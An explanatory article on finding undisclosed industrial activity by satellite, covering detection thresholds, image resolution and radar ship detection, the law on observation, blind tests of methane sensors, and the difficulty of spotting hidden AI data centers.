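# Detecting undisclosed industrial activity by remote sensing: detection thresholds, revisit limits and hidden AI data centers

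## What remote sensing can show about activity nobody has declared

Remote sensing means observing a place from a distance, mostly by satellite or aircraft, without the cooperation of whoever controls it. Governments have used it for decades to count each other's missiles, and regulators, companies and private researchers now use it to watch wetlands, ships, power plants and data centers. For example, a satellite image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction clearings at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October, Khazna Data Centers announced that it was building a large AI data center there. An imagery analyst later reconstructed this sequence in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

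For those five months the work at Ajman was undisclosed activity, meaning that the responsible party had not reported it to the body or public concerned. Nothing suggests that it was unlawful. Nobody discovered the data center in May; the analyst searched the archive later, knowing where to look because Khazna had announced the project. Without that information, someone looking at the May image would have seen two building yards between a power station and a housing development.

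### From signal to accusation

A case based on remote sensing depends on six steps, any of which can fail even if the others succeed. A source emits or reflects a signal, and a sensor records it. An analyst or a program detects something in the record and identifies the object. Someone then compares it with what the operator declared, and someone assigns responsibility.

A data center uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, but remote sensing can miss it because the equipment that would reveal it may be indoors or many miles away. The Federation of American Scientists analyst notes that water-cooled chillers are usually inside the building, that some sites get their electricity from distant plants, and that small data centers can occupy ordinary commercial premises.

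Sometimes a site emits a signal that no sensor records, because cloud covers the site or no satellite is overhead. Ground instruments also leave gaps in coverage, often larger ones. Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu (2020), in *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement*, reported that only 21 percent of US counties had monitors for fine particulate pollution, and cited a satellite-based estimate that about 24 million people lived in counties that the ground monitors had misclassified.

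Detection happens when a person or a program picks something out of the recorded data. A trained analyst goes by color, tone, texture, size, shape, shadow and context. In 1980, two Australian researchers, Löffler and Margules, used this method to identify odd white circles on black-and-white satellite images. They knew how wombats dig, guessed that the circles were warrens, and confirmed it with aerial photographs and visits on foot. Visual analysis is slow, and two analysts may read the same picture differently.

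Programs are faster, and the simplest of them score each pixel by itself. One such score is the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), which dates from 1973:

NDVI = (NIR − Red) / (NIR + Red)

Here NIR and Red are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. Dense green leaves score near +1, bare soil near 0 and water near −1. If a field reflects 50 percent of the near-infrared light and 10 percent of the red, its score is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. If those shares are 30 and 25 percent in a later image, the score drops to about 0.09, and a program that looks for such drops will flag the field. The drop shows that the vegetation has gone, but not whether a mine, a warehouse or a car park will replace it.

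Newer programs learn from labeled examples to recognize whole objects. They may, for instance, detect whether an image contains an oil slick, draw a box around the slick, or mark its exact pixels.

Identifying an object requires knowing what else looks like it. A wide, flat, pale roof may cover a data hall or a warehouse. As a rule of thumb, analysts treat a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges as probably a warehouse. Even a correctly identified substation beside a data hall may serve other users nearby.

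Identifying undeclared activity in satellite images requires a record of what has been declared, such as a boundary on a map or an entry in a register. Handan-Nader and colleagues recount that environmental officials in Massachusetts compared satellite images with permit records by hand and found 3,000 places where somebody had filled in wetland without a permit. The accuracy of such a count depends on the permit records, because a lawful fill looks like a violation if its permit is missing from the file.

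A slick on the sea does not show who caused it. In Canada, a program that the national space agency began funding in 2002 sends satellite reports of suspected spills to surveillance aircraft in real time, and prosecutors have successfully used such evidence in court against suspected dumpers.

A case needs every link to hold, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the six links held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), and the process would miss nearly half of all real cases. The 90% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual rate. Wrong accusations are easier to produce, because one misread roof or one lost permit can be enough.

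"The satellite found it" can mean several different things. Detection means establishing that something is there, identification means establishing what it is, and attribution means establishing whose it is. Proving a violation requires all three, plus evidence that the thing broke a rule that bound the responsible party.

Arms control is the field with the longest experience of that final step. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, divides the work into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Satellites contribute to the monitoring. Analysts then sort the data and compare sources, though some of their findings will remain uncertain. In the evaluation, a government decides whether the other side has complied, which is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Leaders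 have to judge whether an ambiguous activity matters, sometimes when the treaty does not clearly define a breach. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, even if monitoring might miss smaller ones.

### Searching and monitoring

An analyst monitoring a known site has older images for comparison, knows roughly what should appear, and can buy a new image when one is needed. When searching for an unknown site, the analyst starts with a territory and a suspicion that something is in it.

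Finding an unknown data center is so much harder than monitoring a known one that success at monitoring is poor evidence of success at finding. The Federation of American Scientists study uses optical imagery extensively to follow construction at known data centers, but describes such imagery as "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". The buildings may be too generic, and recent images are hard to get.

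Commercial imagery is also expensive, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Imaging 10,000 square kilometers once, an area about the size of Lebanon, would cost about $150,000 at the lowest price. A recent high-resolution image of one known site costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

The rarity of undisclosed sites hampers a search more than price does. In another invented example, a country has 100,000 large buildings, and 20 of them are the kind being sought. A program that flags 95 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would return 19 real sites and about 1,000 false positives, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right. The program's errors would hardly matter if it checked only a short list of suspected sites.

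Searches tend to start with a wide, cheap pass to find candidates, followed by a closer look to confirm them. Between June 2003 and March 2004, researchers identified 274 oil spills in 230 satellite images of the southern Baltic, each covering 400 by 400 kilometers. Even with automated spill detection on that scale, an aircraft still goes out to check. On land, the US Environmental Protection Agency has struggled for decades to locate the country's large industrial livestock farms. Handan-Nader and colleagues chose this as their test case for image-recognition programs because there was no complete list of farms to monitor.

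### What each kind of sensor records

| Sensor | What it measures | What blocks or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Sunlight that surfaces reflect, in visible and near-infrared wavelengths | Night, cloud, smoke, roofs |
| Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) | Echoes of the radar's own microwave pulses, which depend on shape and surface roughness | Roofs; radar shadow behind hills and tall buildings. It works at night and through cloud |
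| Thermal infrared | Radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature | Cloud; surroundings as warm as the source |
| Gas spectrometer | Wavelengths of light that a particular gas absorbs, and from them the amount of gas in the air | Cloud; wind that thins the plume; darkness, if the instrument relies on sunlight |
| Night-light camera | Electric light and flames after dark | Cloud, moonlight, glare from neighboring sites |

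None of these instruments records what happens under a roof, but they can provide indirect evidence of it. Thermal sensors may detect waste heat, and images taken during construction can show foundations from which an analyst might estimate how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

A good measurement can also fail to identify a specific source. When Chinese authorities curbed emissions for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, satellite data showed a 43 percent fall in nitrogen dioxide over the city. This is strong evidence that the curbs worked, but it does not identify any individual factory.

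### Who looks, and by what right

Intelligence agencies have used remote sensing to look for undeclared activity the longest. Arms control treaties refer to their satellites, radars and listening posts as "national technical means of verification". *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (Krepon, 2010) calls this a polite way of saying spy satellites. States run these systems whether or not a treaty is in force, and much of what they collect stays secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also has its own team of image analysts.

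Regulators began using remote sensing later. CleanSeaNet has watched for oil spills on behalf of 27 European countries since 2007, and Australian authorities have used aerial photographs in court as evidence of illegal land clearing. A 2010 review concluded that satellites could help monitor compliance with a significant number of the 106 EU laws it considered, but found the practice "more theoretical than applied".

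Most of the change since then has come from outside government. Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell images to anyone who can pay. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a model of the data center industry that draws on these images, and the research institute Epoch AI publishes annotated images of large AI sites. In 2025, campaigners arranged a flight over the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis. These groups can show the public the images behind their claims, unlike an intelligence agency, but they cannot compel anyone to allow an inspection afterwards.

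All of them depend on the legal rule that a state may bar foreign aircraft from its airspace but has no right to bar satellites from passing overhead. The main text on civil observation is the UN General Assembly's *Principles relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* (1986), which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Agreement had been slow. According to *United Nations principles on remote sensing*, a history of the negotiations up to 1980, delegates were still divided over who should receive the data and whether to classify images by their sharpness.

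The final principles contain no such classes and do not make observation depend on the consent of the observed state. That state instead has a right to obtain the data about its own territory without discrimination and at reasonable cost. Observing states must respect its sovereignty over its natural resources and must not harm its "legitimate rights and interests", a phrase that the UN General Assembly did not define. If they hold information that could avert harm to the natural environment, they must disclose it to the states concerned. They also bear international responsibility for satellites that private companies operate.

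However, a General Assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, and this one defines remote sensing narrowly, as observation meant to improve natural resources management, land use and environmental protection. That definition covers a survey of methane leaks but not photography of missile silos. It would cover a search for undeclared AI computing only under a very broad reading of "land use".

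The United States and the Soviet Union first set separate rules for military observation in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972). Under Article XII, each side agreed to use its national technical means in accordance with international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. Neither had to change its existing construction practices. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), a US space research organization, reprints the same wording from the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, and Gleason (2020) traces it through later nuclear treaties and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

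These promises bound the parties only to one another, and only for checking that particular treaty. The New START treaty of 2010 even exempted cover and concealment practices at missile bases. The promises don't cover ordinary factories or data centers, or commercial satellites taking pictures for a newspaper.

Even that protection weakened when New START expired on 5 February 2026, because its non-interference clause expired too, as Wilson noted in *A New Era*. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty has a similar clause and, according to Krepon in 2010, renewed automatically every five years unless a party gave notice. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists a new agreement on non-interference among the priorities for new talks. If an early-warning satellite now goes blind, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun.

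In October 2026, US officials accused Russia of steering a military satellite to within an estimated 200 meters of a commercial radar-imaging satellite whose Finnish operator, ICEYE, supplies Ukraine. Russia called the claims "absurd" (Eckel, *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*). By December, Russia had also stopped giving the United Nations the details of its military satellites that a 1970s convention requires, although outside trackers can still follow the satellites (*Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*).

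The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* outlines an interim nuclear agreement that would rely more heavily on satellites and do without on-site inspections. Each side would keep to New START's limits, resume data exchanges, refrain from interfering with the other's monitoring, and deliberately expose its weapons to the other's satellites. The owner of an undeclared factory does not give observers this kind of help.

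## How small an object an optical or radar image can reveal

Without such help, pixel size sets the first limit on the detail an observer can see. Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 m, the camera records a single brightness in each color for each 10 by 10 m square, so everything inside the square blends together. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, take visible and near-infrared pictures at 10 m. Planet Labs sells pictures at about 3 m, and the sharpest images in common commercial use are at about 0.3 m.

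Sentinel-2 imaged the Ajman site on 14 October 2024, the day before Khazna announced its data center. The Federation of American Scientists analyst could see the outline of the plot and a dark brown line inside it, which suggested disturbed ground. A sharper image from a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road. Sentinel-2's ten-meter pixels were enough to show that work had started but too coarse to identify the kind of work.

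### Why detecting takes fewer pixels than identifying

An object smaller than a pixel can still show up, because it changes the pixel's average brightness:

change in brightness = share of the pixel that the object fills × (reflectance of the object − reflectance of its surroundings)

Suppose a shed with a white roof, 5 by 5 m, stands on dark asphalt and fills a quarter of one 10 m pixel. If the roof reflects 70 percent of the light and the asphalt 10 percent, the pixel is 15 percentage points brighter than its neighbors. Noise from random sensor error and natural variation in the ground's brightness might shift a pixel by 2 points, so the shed stands out. On pale concrete that reflects 60 percent, the same shed adds only 2.5 points and is easy to miss.

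Even on the asphalt, a truck or a patch of fresh concrete could produce the same bright pixel as a shed. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to see an outline and some internal detail, which requires many pixels across the object.

Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps activity at sea, has difficulty identifying small fishing boats. It looks for them in Planet's 3 m images, where a boat 5 to 10 m long fills only a handful of pixels. *Ask Global Fishing Watch* (Vargas Poulsen, 2026) explains that such a boat is easy to confuse with sun glint, a whitecap or another boat's wake, so the program's first pass returns many false detections along with the boats.

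### Grading an image by what an analyst can do with it

Two images with the same ground sample distance (the pixel size on the ground) can differ greatly in usefulness because of haze, blur and poor contrast. US intelligence agencies therefore graded images by the tasks they support. According to SpaceNews, their scale, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), came from a joint team that two officials, John Hicks and Bob Kohler, created in 1972. An image's rating, from 0 to 9, is the level of the hardest task an analyst could perform with it.

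The *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* gives examples for each level, many of them from industry and transport. The distances in the table are approximate equivalents. Each is the smallest separation at which two objects can be told apart, which is usually somewhat larger than one pixel.

| Level | Resolved distance | Example in a visible-light image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 9 m | Detect a medium-sized port |
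| 2 | 4.5–9 m | Detect a large building, such as a factory |
| 3 | 2.5–4.5 m | Detect a train, but not its individual cars |
| 4 | 1.2–2.5 m | Identify individual tracks and switching points in a rail yard |
| 5 | 0.75–1.2 m | Identify individual rail cars by type, such as flat or box |
| 6 | 0.4–0.75 m | Identify a car as a sedan or a station wagon |
| 7 | 0.2–0.4 m | Identify individual railroad ties |
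| 8 | 0.1–0.2 m | Identify the windshield wipers on a vehicle |
| 9 | Under 0.1 m | Detect individual spikes in railroad ties |

Level 0 is for images that nobody can interpret, for example because cloud covers the target, so even a very sharp camera can produce one.

For identification, the guide requires an analyst to name the object's type from its configuration and detailed parts, using only the image. The guide also includes a step between detection and identification, in which the analyst determines that two objects are of different types.

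Identifying an object takes more detail than detecting it. In the rail examples, an analyst can detect a train at level 3 but needs level 5 to name the type of each car. This requires a resolution of about 1 m instead of about 3.5 m, so each car covers roughly 12 times as many pixels.

The *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* also prints versions of the scale for infrared and radar images. At level 3 in the infrared, an analyst can identify the hot flues between a power plant's boiler hall and its smokestacks, and at level 4 can detect a transformer yard 50 m square in a city. A radar image at level 5 allows an analyst to count rail cars, whereas a visible-light image at that level also reveals their types.

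The grades involve judgment. Most images contain no trains, so the analyst has to imagine one in the scene and estimate whether it would be recognizable. Two analysts will occasionally grade the same image differently.

### A fan, a container and a hall

The next table shows how many pixels three objects fill: a round cooling fan 2 m across, a shipping container 12 m long and 2.4 m wide, and a hall 100 m square.

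| Ground sample distance | Fan | Container | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.03 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 3 m | 0.35 | 3.2 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 m | 13 | 115 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 m | 35 | 320 | 111,000 |

At 10 m per pixel, the hall covers 10 by 10 pixels. An analyst can detect a large building and measure it roughly, but will find little to distinguish a factory from a warehouse. The container at best slightly brightens one or two pixels. The fan changes its pixel by about 3 percent of the contrast between fan and roof, a change that almost any unevenness in the roof would hide.

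At 3 m, the container is a streak four pixels long and less than one pixel wide, which could equally be a truck. The fan still fills only a third of a pixel at 3 m, but it is four pixels across at 0.5 m and nearly seven at 0.3 m. Actual results are a little worse than those in the table because an object rarely lines up with the pixel grid and its edges spread into neighboring pixels.

Objects are easier to identify when they appear in a regular pattern. One blob four pixels wide could be many things, but 20 of them in evenly spaced rows on a roof are probably machinery. The Federation of American Scientists study treats 50 cm as the minimum resolution for picking out a data center's outdoor equipment, and notes that the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 cm.

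### Why wide coverage and fine detail compete

Covering the same area with 0.3 m pixels instead of 10 m pixels takes about 1,100 times as many. An image of 10,000 square kilometers needs 100 million pixels at 10 m and about 110 billion at 0.3 m. A satellite's camera has a fixed number of detectors side by side, and the satellite can transmit a limited amount of data while in contact with the ground, so both limit how much area it can image at finer resolution. A standard Sentinel-2 image is 10,980 pixels wide, or about 110 km at 10 m per pixel. The same number of pixels at 0.3 m would span 3.3 km.

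Smaller pixels also receive less light. A 0.3 m pixel covers about one-thousandth of the ground area of a 10 m pixel, so its value is noisier unless the satellite has a larger telescope or collects light for longer.

Radar also involves a trade-off between resolution and coverage. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, a 2022 study of almost 1.2 million square kilometers of ocean, acknowledges that sharper radar images would probably have shown more vessels but covered less water. Anyone searching a whole country or ocean at once therefore accepts a higher detection threshold than someone watching a single site.

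### How synthetic aperture radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses down and to one side of the satellite's path and records the echoes. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. If one object is 15 m farther from the satellite than another, its echo arrives a tenth of a microsecond later, which is enough to distinguish the two objects.

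Echo delay separates objects across the satellite's path but not along it. The radar beam spreads as it travels, and its width at the surface is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the antenna's length. For a wavelength of 5.5 cm, a distance of 800 km and an antenna of 12 m, the width is about 3.7 km, so two ships a kilometer apart along the path would appear as one.

The satellite's movement solves the problem. While the satellite flies past, a ship stays within the beam for many pulses, and the distance between them changes slightly from one pulse to the next, in a pattern that depends on where the ship lies along the path. A computer combines the echoes as if a single antenna several kilometers long, the "synthetic aperture", had received them all. In principle, this method can resolve detail of about half the real antenna's length, here 6 m, at any distance. Modes that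 cover a wide strip are less sharp, and the one that the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 radar satellites use over most coasts has a resolution of about 20 m.

Radar is well suited to detecting ships. Because the pulses arrive at an angle, smooth water reflects them away from the satellite and appears dark in the image. A ship's metal hull and superstructure form right angles that reflect the pulses straight back. A metal boat can therefore show up even if it is smaller than a pixel, while a wooden or fiberglass boat of the same size may not. Wind makes detection harder because waves return more of the signal than smooth water does, and small boats are lost among these unwanted background echoes, called clutter.

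The largest published test of the method is by Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*. Their program compares each pixel with a ring of pixels around it and flags the pixel if

x > μ + nσ

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ is the average brightness of the ring, σ is its standard deviation (how much the ring's pixels vary) and n is a number that the researchers chose. They used values from 14 to 24, adjusted for each satellite and period.

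An example with invented figures shows why the same rule detects objects less well on land. If open water has an average brightness of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the program with n = 14 flags anything brighter than 3.8, including a steel object with a brightness of 10. In an industrial district, walls, fences and trucks also send pulses straight back. If the average there is 5 and the standard deviation is 5, the cutoff rises to 75 and the program misses the same object. Lowering n enough to detect it would also make the program flag many fences.

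Paolo and colleagues' program detected fewer ships where they lay less than a kilometer apart, because each ship brightened the background against which the program measured the others. The researchers excluded the first kilometer from shore, where rocks and uncertain coastlines caused problems, and areas with a lot of sea ice. They also had to remove vehicles on coastal highways. SAR calculates position from changes in distance, so it misplaces moving objects, and these vehicles can appear more than a kilometer from the road, sometimes in the water. Correcting for this removed about 1 percent of detections.

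Clutter interferes less with detecting stationary objects, because images from different dates can be combined. To find oil platforms and wind turbines, the researchers took the median of six months of images, pixel by pixel. This removed ships, since each one was in a given spot on only a few dates, and reduced the random echoes from waves. About 28,000 structures remained worldwide at the end of 2021.

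### Counting ships that public tracking misses

The study covered 2017 to 2021 and more than 15 percent of the ocean, mostly coastal waters, where over 75 percent of industrial activity at sea takes place. The researchers detected 23.1 million vessels in Sentinel-1 images and compared them with 53 billion positions from the automatic identification system (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity and location by radio.

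The researchers also used AIS to measure how reliably their program detected ships. They took ships that had broadcast a position within two minutes of an image and checked how many the program had found. The article's main text gives a detection rate above 70 percent for 25 m vessels and above 90 percent for vessels of 50 m or more, while its methods section gives about 80 percent for vessels between 25 and 50 m and more than 95 percent for longer ones. The rate falls steeply below 25 m. The researchers had set their thresholds to catch 60 percent of vessels 15 to 20 m long, and they missed most of those under 15 m.

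These rates come from ships that broadcast. If those that don't are more often made of wood, the program probably finds a smaller share of them.

To estimate false positives, the researchers looked at remote waters with few ships, most of which carry AIS. They counted every unmatched detection there as an error and estimated a false-positive rate of about 2 percent for the whole data set, though the true rate is probably lower. That average mostly reflects busy waters, so false positives make up a larger share of detections where ships are rare.

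Deciding which ships were untracked took more than laying one map over another. A ship at 10 knots moves about 300 m a minute, so if its last broadcast came ten minutes before the image, it could be anywhere within 3 km. In a crowded strait several radar detections may fit. The researchers used a year of AIS data to calculate where a ship of a given class and speed was likely to be after a given time, and scored each possible pairing:

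score = p × L_detect × L_match

Here p is the likelihood of finding the ship at that spot, L_detect is the chance that the radar image would have included the ship and revealed it, and L_match depends on how closely the ship's registered length agrees with its length in the image. They estimated that 17 million ships with AIS should have appeared in the images, and chose the minimum score that produced 17 million matches. The total therefore rests on a reasonable estimate, but individual matches may be wrong. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a proposal for combining radar with other data, cautions researchers against calling an unmatched radar detection a "dark vessel" unless they document their matching rule.

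Between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other vessels. Asia had 70 percent of the fishing vessels in the radar images, whereas AIS data alone had suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing. The densest concentration of fishing vessels in the world from 2017 to 2019 was off the west of the Korean Peninsula, at about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometers. It peaked each May, during China's moratorium on fishing in its own waters.

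The label "fishing" in these results is an inference, because a 30 m trawler covers only a pixel or two at 20 m resolution, far too little to identify it. A second program classified each vessel from its estimated length and its surroundings, including water depth, temperature, distance from port and nearby traffic. In a test, it classified about 90 percent of the ships correctly. Paolo and colleagues warn that it may mistake pleasure boats for fishing vessels near wealthy cities. Their overall count of fishing vessels is still probably too low, because many industrial fishing boats are only 10 to 20 m long.

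### Why an untracked ship may be lawful

Paolo and colleagues use the phrase "not publicly tracked" for any vessel missing from public AIS data. Many such vessels have broken no rule, because the requirement to carry AIS depends on the country and on the vessel's size and activity. Some fishing boats report to their governments through separate vessel monitoring systems, whose data are not public.

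Other vessels broadcast their positions by AIS, but the data doesn't reach anyone outside the area. Satellites receive AIS poorly in some coastal waters, and some governments restrict the data that receivers on land collect. Most of the untracked cargo and energy vessels in the study were in Asian waters with poor reception, and many of them may have been transmitting normally. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025), a study of the Baltic, lists two other reasons for missing signals: some crews forget to switch the transponder on, and others prefer to go unnoticed, for legitimate or illegitimate reasons.

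That study estimates that 21 percent of Baltic vessels are untracked. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) gives 16 percent for Tokyo Bay overall, 9 percent for non-fishing vessels and 87 percent for fishing vessels. Both studies took their figures from the data of Paolo and colleagues, so neither is independent confirmation, and the Tokyo study also had to extrapolate.

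More recent radar evidence comes from marine protected areas, where fishing is more likely to be illegal. Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, found industrial fishing vessels in 47 percent of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67 percent of the detections there were untracked. The untracked share was about the same outside protected areas, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, so being untracked is weak evidence on its own that a vessel is fishing where it should not. Being untracked is more suspicious in the waters of EU states, where AIS is mandatory and the researchers still found untracked fishing vessels in protected areas.

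Another study in the same issue of *Science* compared areas that strictly ban industrial fishing with unprotected coastal waters and found nine times fewer fishing vessels per square kilometer in the former, as Oceanographic Magazine reported. This is compatible with Seguin and colleagues' finding that untracked vessels made up 80 percent of detections in the most restrictive category of protected area, because that is 80 percent of a small total. How much of the difference is due to the bans remains in dispute. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness explained the number of vessels there better than its management category did.

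A 2026 study looked at a narrower group, ships that carry AIS but appear to switch it off. Criminologists counted more than 3,600 gaps in AIS transmission over three years off 23 West African countries. About 1,058 involved ships flying flags of convenience, meaning their owners had registered them in a foreign country, often one with lighter rules. FIU News' *Now you see them* reports that 11 ships accounted for 73 percent of those cases. Neither a gap nor a flag of convenience proves illegal fishing, and Stephen Pires, one of the researchers, recommends that authorities board those 11 ships and ask for their documents.

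## How small a gas leak a satellite can detect

Paolo and colleagues could measure their detection rate only on ships that broadcast their positions. Methane researchers avoid this limitation by creating the source themselves. They release a metered flow of gas while a satellite passes overhead, then ask analysts who don't know the flow to judge whether gas is present and estimate how much is being released. These tests are the best model for establishing a detection threshold, the smallest source that a sensor finds with a stated probability under stated conditions.

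Methane is the main component of natural gas. It escapes from wells, pipelines, coal mines and landfills, and over 20 years it warms the climate more than 80 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. It is colorless, so an operator may fail to report a leak because nobody has noticed it.

### How a spectrometer measures methane

The satellites in these tests measure sunlight that has passed down through the atmosphere, reflected off the ground and passed up again. Methane absorbs some of that light at particular infrared wavelengths, mainly around 1,650 and 2,300 nanometers. At any one of them, the light that reaches the sensor is

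I = I₀ × e^(−k × m)

where I₀ is the light that would arrive without the leak, k is how strongly methane absorbs at that wavelength, and m is the extra methane in the light's path. If k × m is 0.02, the sensor receives about 2 percent less light.

A dark road also sends back less light, so a drop at one wavelength proves little. A spectrometer therefore measures many narrow bands of wavelengths and looks for methane's characteristic pattern of absorption across them. The dominant technique, according to *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025), is the matched filter. A program averages the spectra of the pixels in a scene to get a typical background, and calculates how much of methane's pattern best explains the difference between each pixel and that background:

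a = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t)

Here a is the pixel's estimated excess methane, x is its spectrum, μ is the average spectrum, and t is the simulated change in the spectrum from one unit of extra methane. Σ describes how much the brightness at each wavelength varies across the scene and how the wavelengths vary together. Dividing by Σ gives less weight to wavelengths that vary a lot for other reasons, such as changes in soil.

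Sentinel-2 and the US Landsat satellites measure methane through two broad bands, near 1,610 and 2,200 nanometers. Methane absorbs more light in the second. Analysts compare the ratio of brightness in the two bands with the ratio on a day without a plume. This works for large leaks, but a small change in the ground can shift the ratio as much as a small leak does.

### From a plume to an emission rate

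The result is a map of excess methane, on which an analyst or a program has to outline the plume. The supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* describes how teams' methods differ. Carbon Mapper, a US nonprofit, uses a program that estimates the noise in each scene and groups connected pixels that exceed it. GHGSat, a Canadian company, usually starts at the source and works outward through neighboring pixels. At Kayrros, a French company, analysts draw the outline by hand.

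Most teams then calculate the emission rate from the gas inside the outline:

Q = U × IME / L

Q is the emission rate, U is the speed of the wind carrying the plume, IME ("integrated mass enhancement") is the total excess methane inside the plume's outline, and L is the plume's length, often taken as the square root of its area. Gas moving at speed U crosses the plume in L/U seconds, so the plume holds roughly what the source emitted in that time.

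Suppose a plume covers 100 pixels, each 30 by 30 m, with an average excess of 1 gram of methane per square meter. Its area is 90,000 square meters, so it contains 90 kg of excess gas and L is 300 m. The wind 10 m above the ground blows at 4 m per second. Kayrros converts that figure (U₁₀) into an effective speed for the plume:

U = 0.34 × U₁₀ + 0.44

This gives 1.8 m per second. The gas needs 167 seconds to travel 300 m, so the source emits 90 kg every 167 seconds. That is 0.54 kg per second, or about 1.9 metric tons per hour (t/h).

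Suppose the weather data was wrong and the wind was really 5 m per second. The effective speed becomes 2.14 m per second and the rate becomes 2.3 t/h. A 25 percent increase in the wind raises the estimate from the same image by 19 percent. Carbon Mapper uses the wind speed without converting it, so its estimate would rise by the full 25 percent.

The choice of outline has a limited effect on the estimate, because a more generous outline increases both the mass and the length L. If a second analyst adds 50 faint pixels that hold another 15 kg, L grows to 367 m and the estimate falls slightly, to 1.85 t/h.

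### Blind tests in the Arizona desert

In the autumn of 2021, Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues ran what they believe was the first single-blind test of how well satellites detect and measure methane emissions, reported in *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* (2023). Over 19 days, the researchers released between 0.20 and 7.2 t/h of methane from a stack in the desert as five satellites passed over. Five teams of analysts knew the dates and the location to within 150 m, but not the flow rate.

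The teams gave 36 verdicts on images taken while gas was flowing, and detected it in 32 (89 percent). They reported no false positives, but this was barely tested, because the researchers withheld the gas for only one image, which three teams judged correctly. The teams gave no verdict in ten other cases, because of cloud or other image problems, or because nobody had pointed the satellite at the site.

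Three-quarters of the estimated rates were within 50 percent of the metered flow, and the errors ranged from 68 percent too low to 110 percent too high. The teams first used wind speeds from weather models, which were 19 percent too low on average. When Sherwin and colleagues gave them wind measurements from the site, their estimates rose by an average of 20 percent, roughly as the formula predicts.

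*Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) reports a second, larger and harder test in late 2022, with releases limited to between about 0.03 and 1.5 t/h. Six teams analyzed images from 82 satellite passes. Of their 87 verdicts on real emissions, 46 were correct detections (53 percent) and 41 were misses, 25 of them with Sentinel-2 and Landsat images. Smaller releases probably explain most of the drop in detection rate from the first test.

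The table gives the smallest release that any team detected with each satellite in the second test. Strip width is the width of ground that the satellite images in one pass.

| Satellite | Strip width | Smallest release detected |
|---|---|---|
| WorldView-3 (US, commercial) | 13 km | 0.033 t/h |
| GHGSat (Canada, commercial) | 12 km | 0.40 t/h |
| PRISMA (Italy) | 30 km | 0.41 t/h |
| Ziyuan 1 (China) | 60 km | 1.0 t/h |
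| Sentinel-2 (Europe) | 290 km | 1.1 t/h |
| EnMAP (Germany) | 30 km | 1.1 t/h |
| Gaofen 5 (China) | 60 km | 1.3 t/h |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (US) | 185 km | 1.4 t/h |

The ninth, China's Huanjing 2, passed over only when no gas was flowing.

Some of these figures depend more on the test schedule than on the satellite. GHGSat collected only one usable image while gas was flowing, at 0.40 t/h, but it had detected a release of 0.20 t/h a year earlier. PRISMA's 0.41 t/h was the smallest release the researchers made during any of its passes. EnMAP, Ziyuan 1 and Gaofen 5 have instruments similar to PRISMA's, so Sherwin and colleagues expect them to detect releases of less than 1 t/h in good conditions.

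The results depended on the analysts as much as on the cameras, so a detection threshold applies to a satellite and a particular method of analysis together. From the same Sentinel-2 data, the company Orbio Earth correctly judged every valid release, while a team from Nanjing University detected none. Of the teams that judged a cloudy WorldView-3 image from 22 November, taken while 0.43 t/h was flowing, two detected the release, one missed it and one declined to judge.

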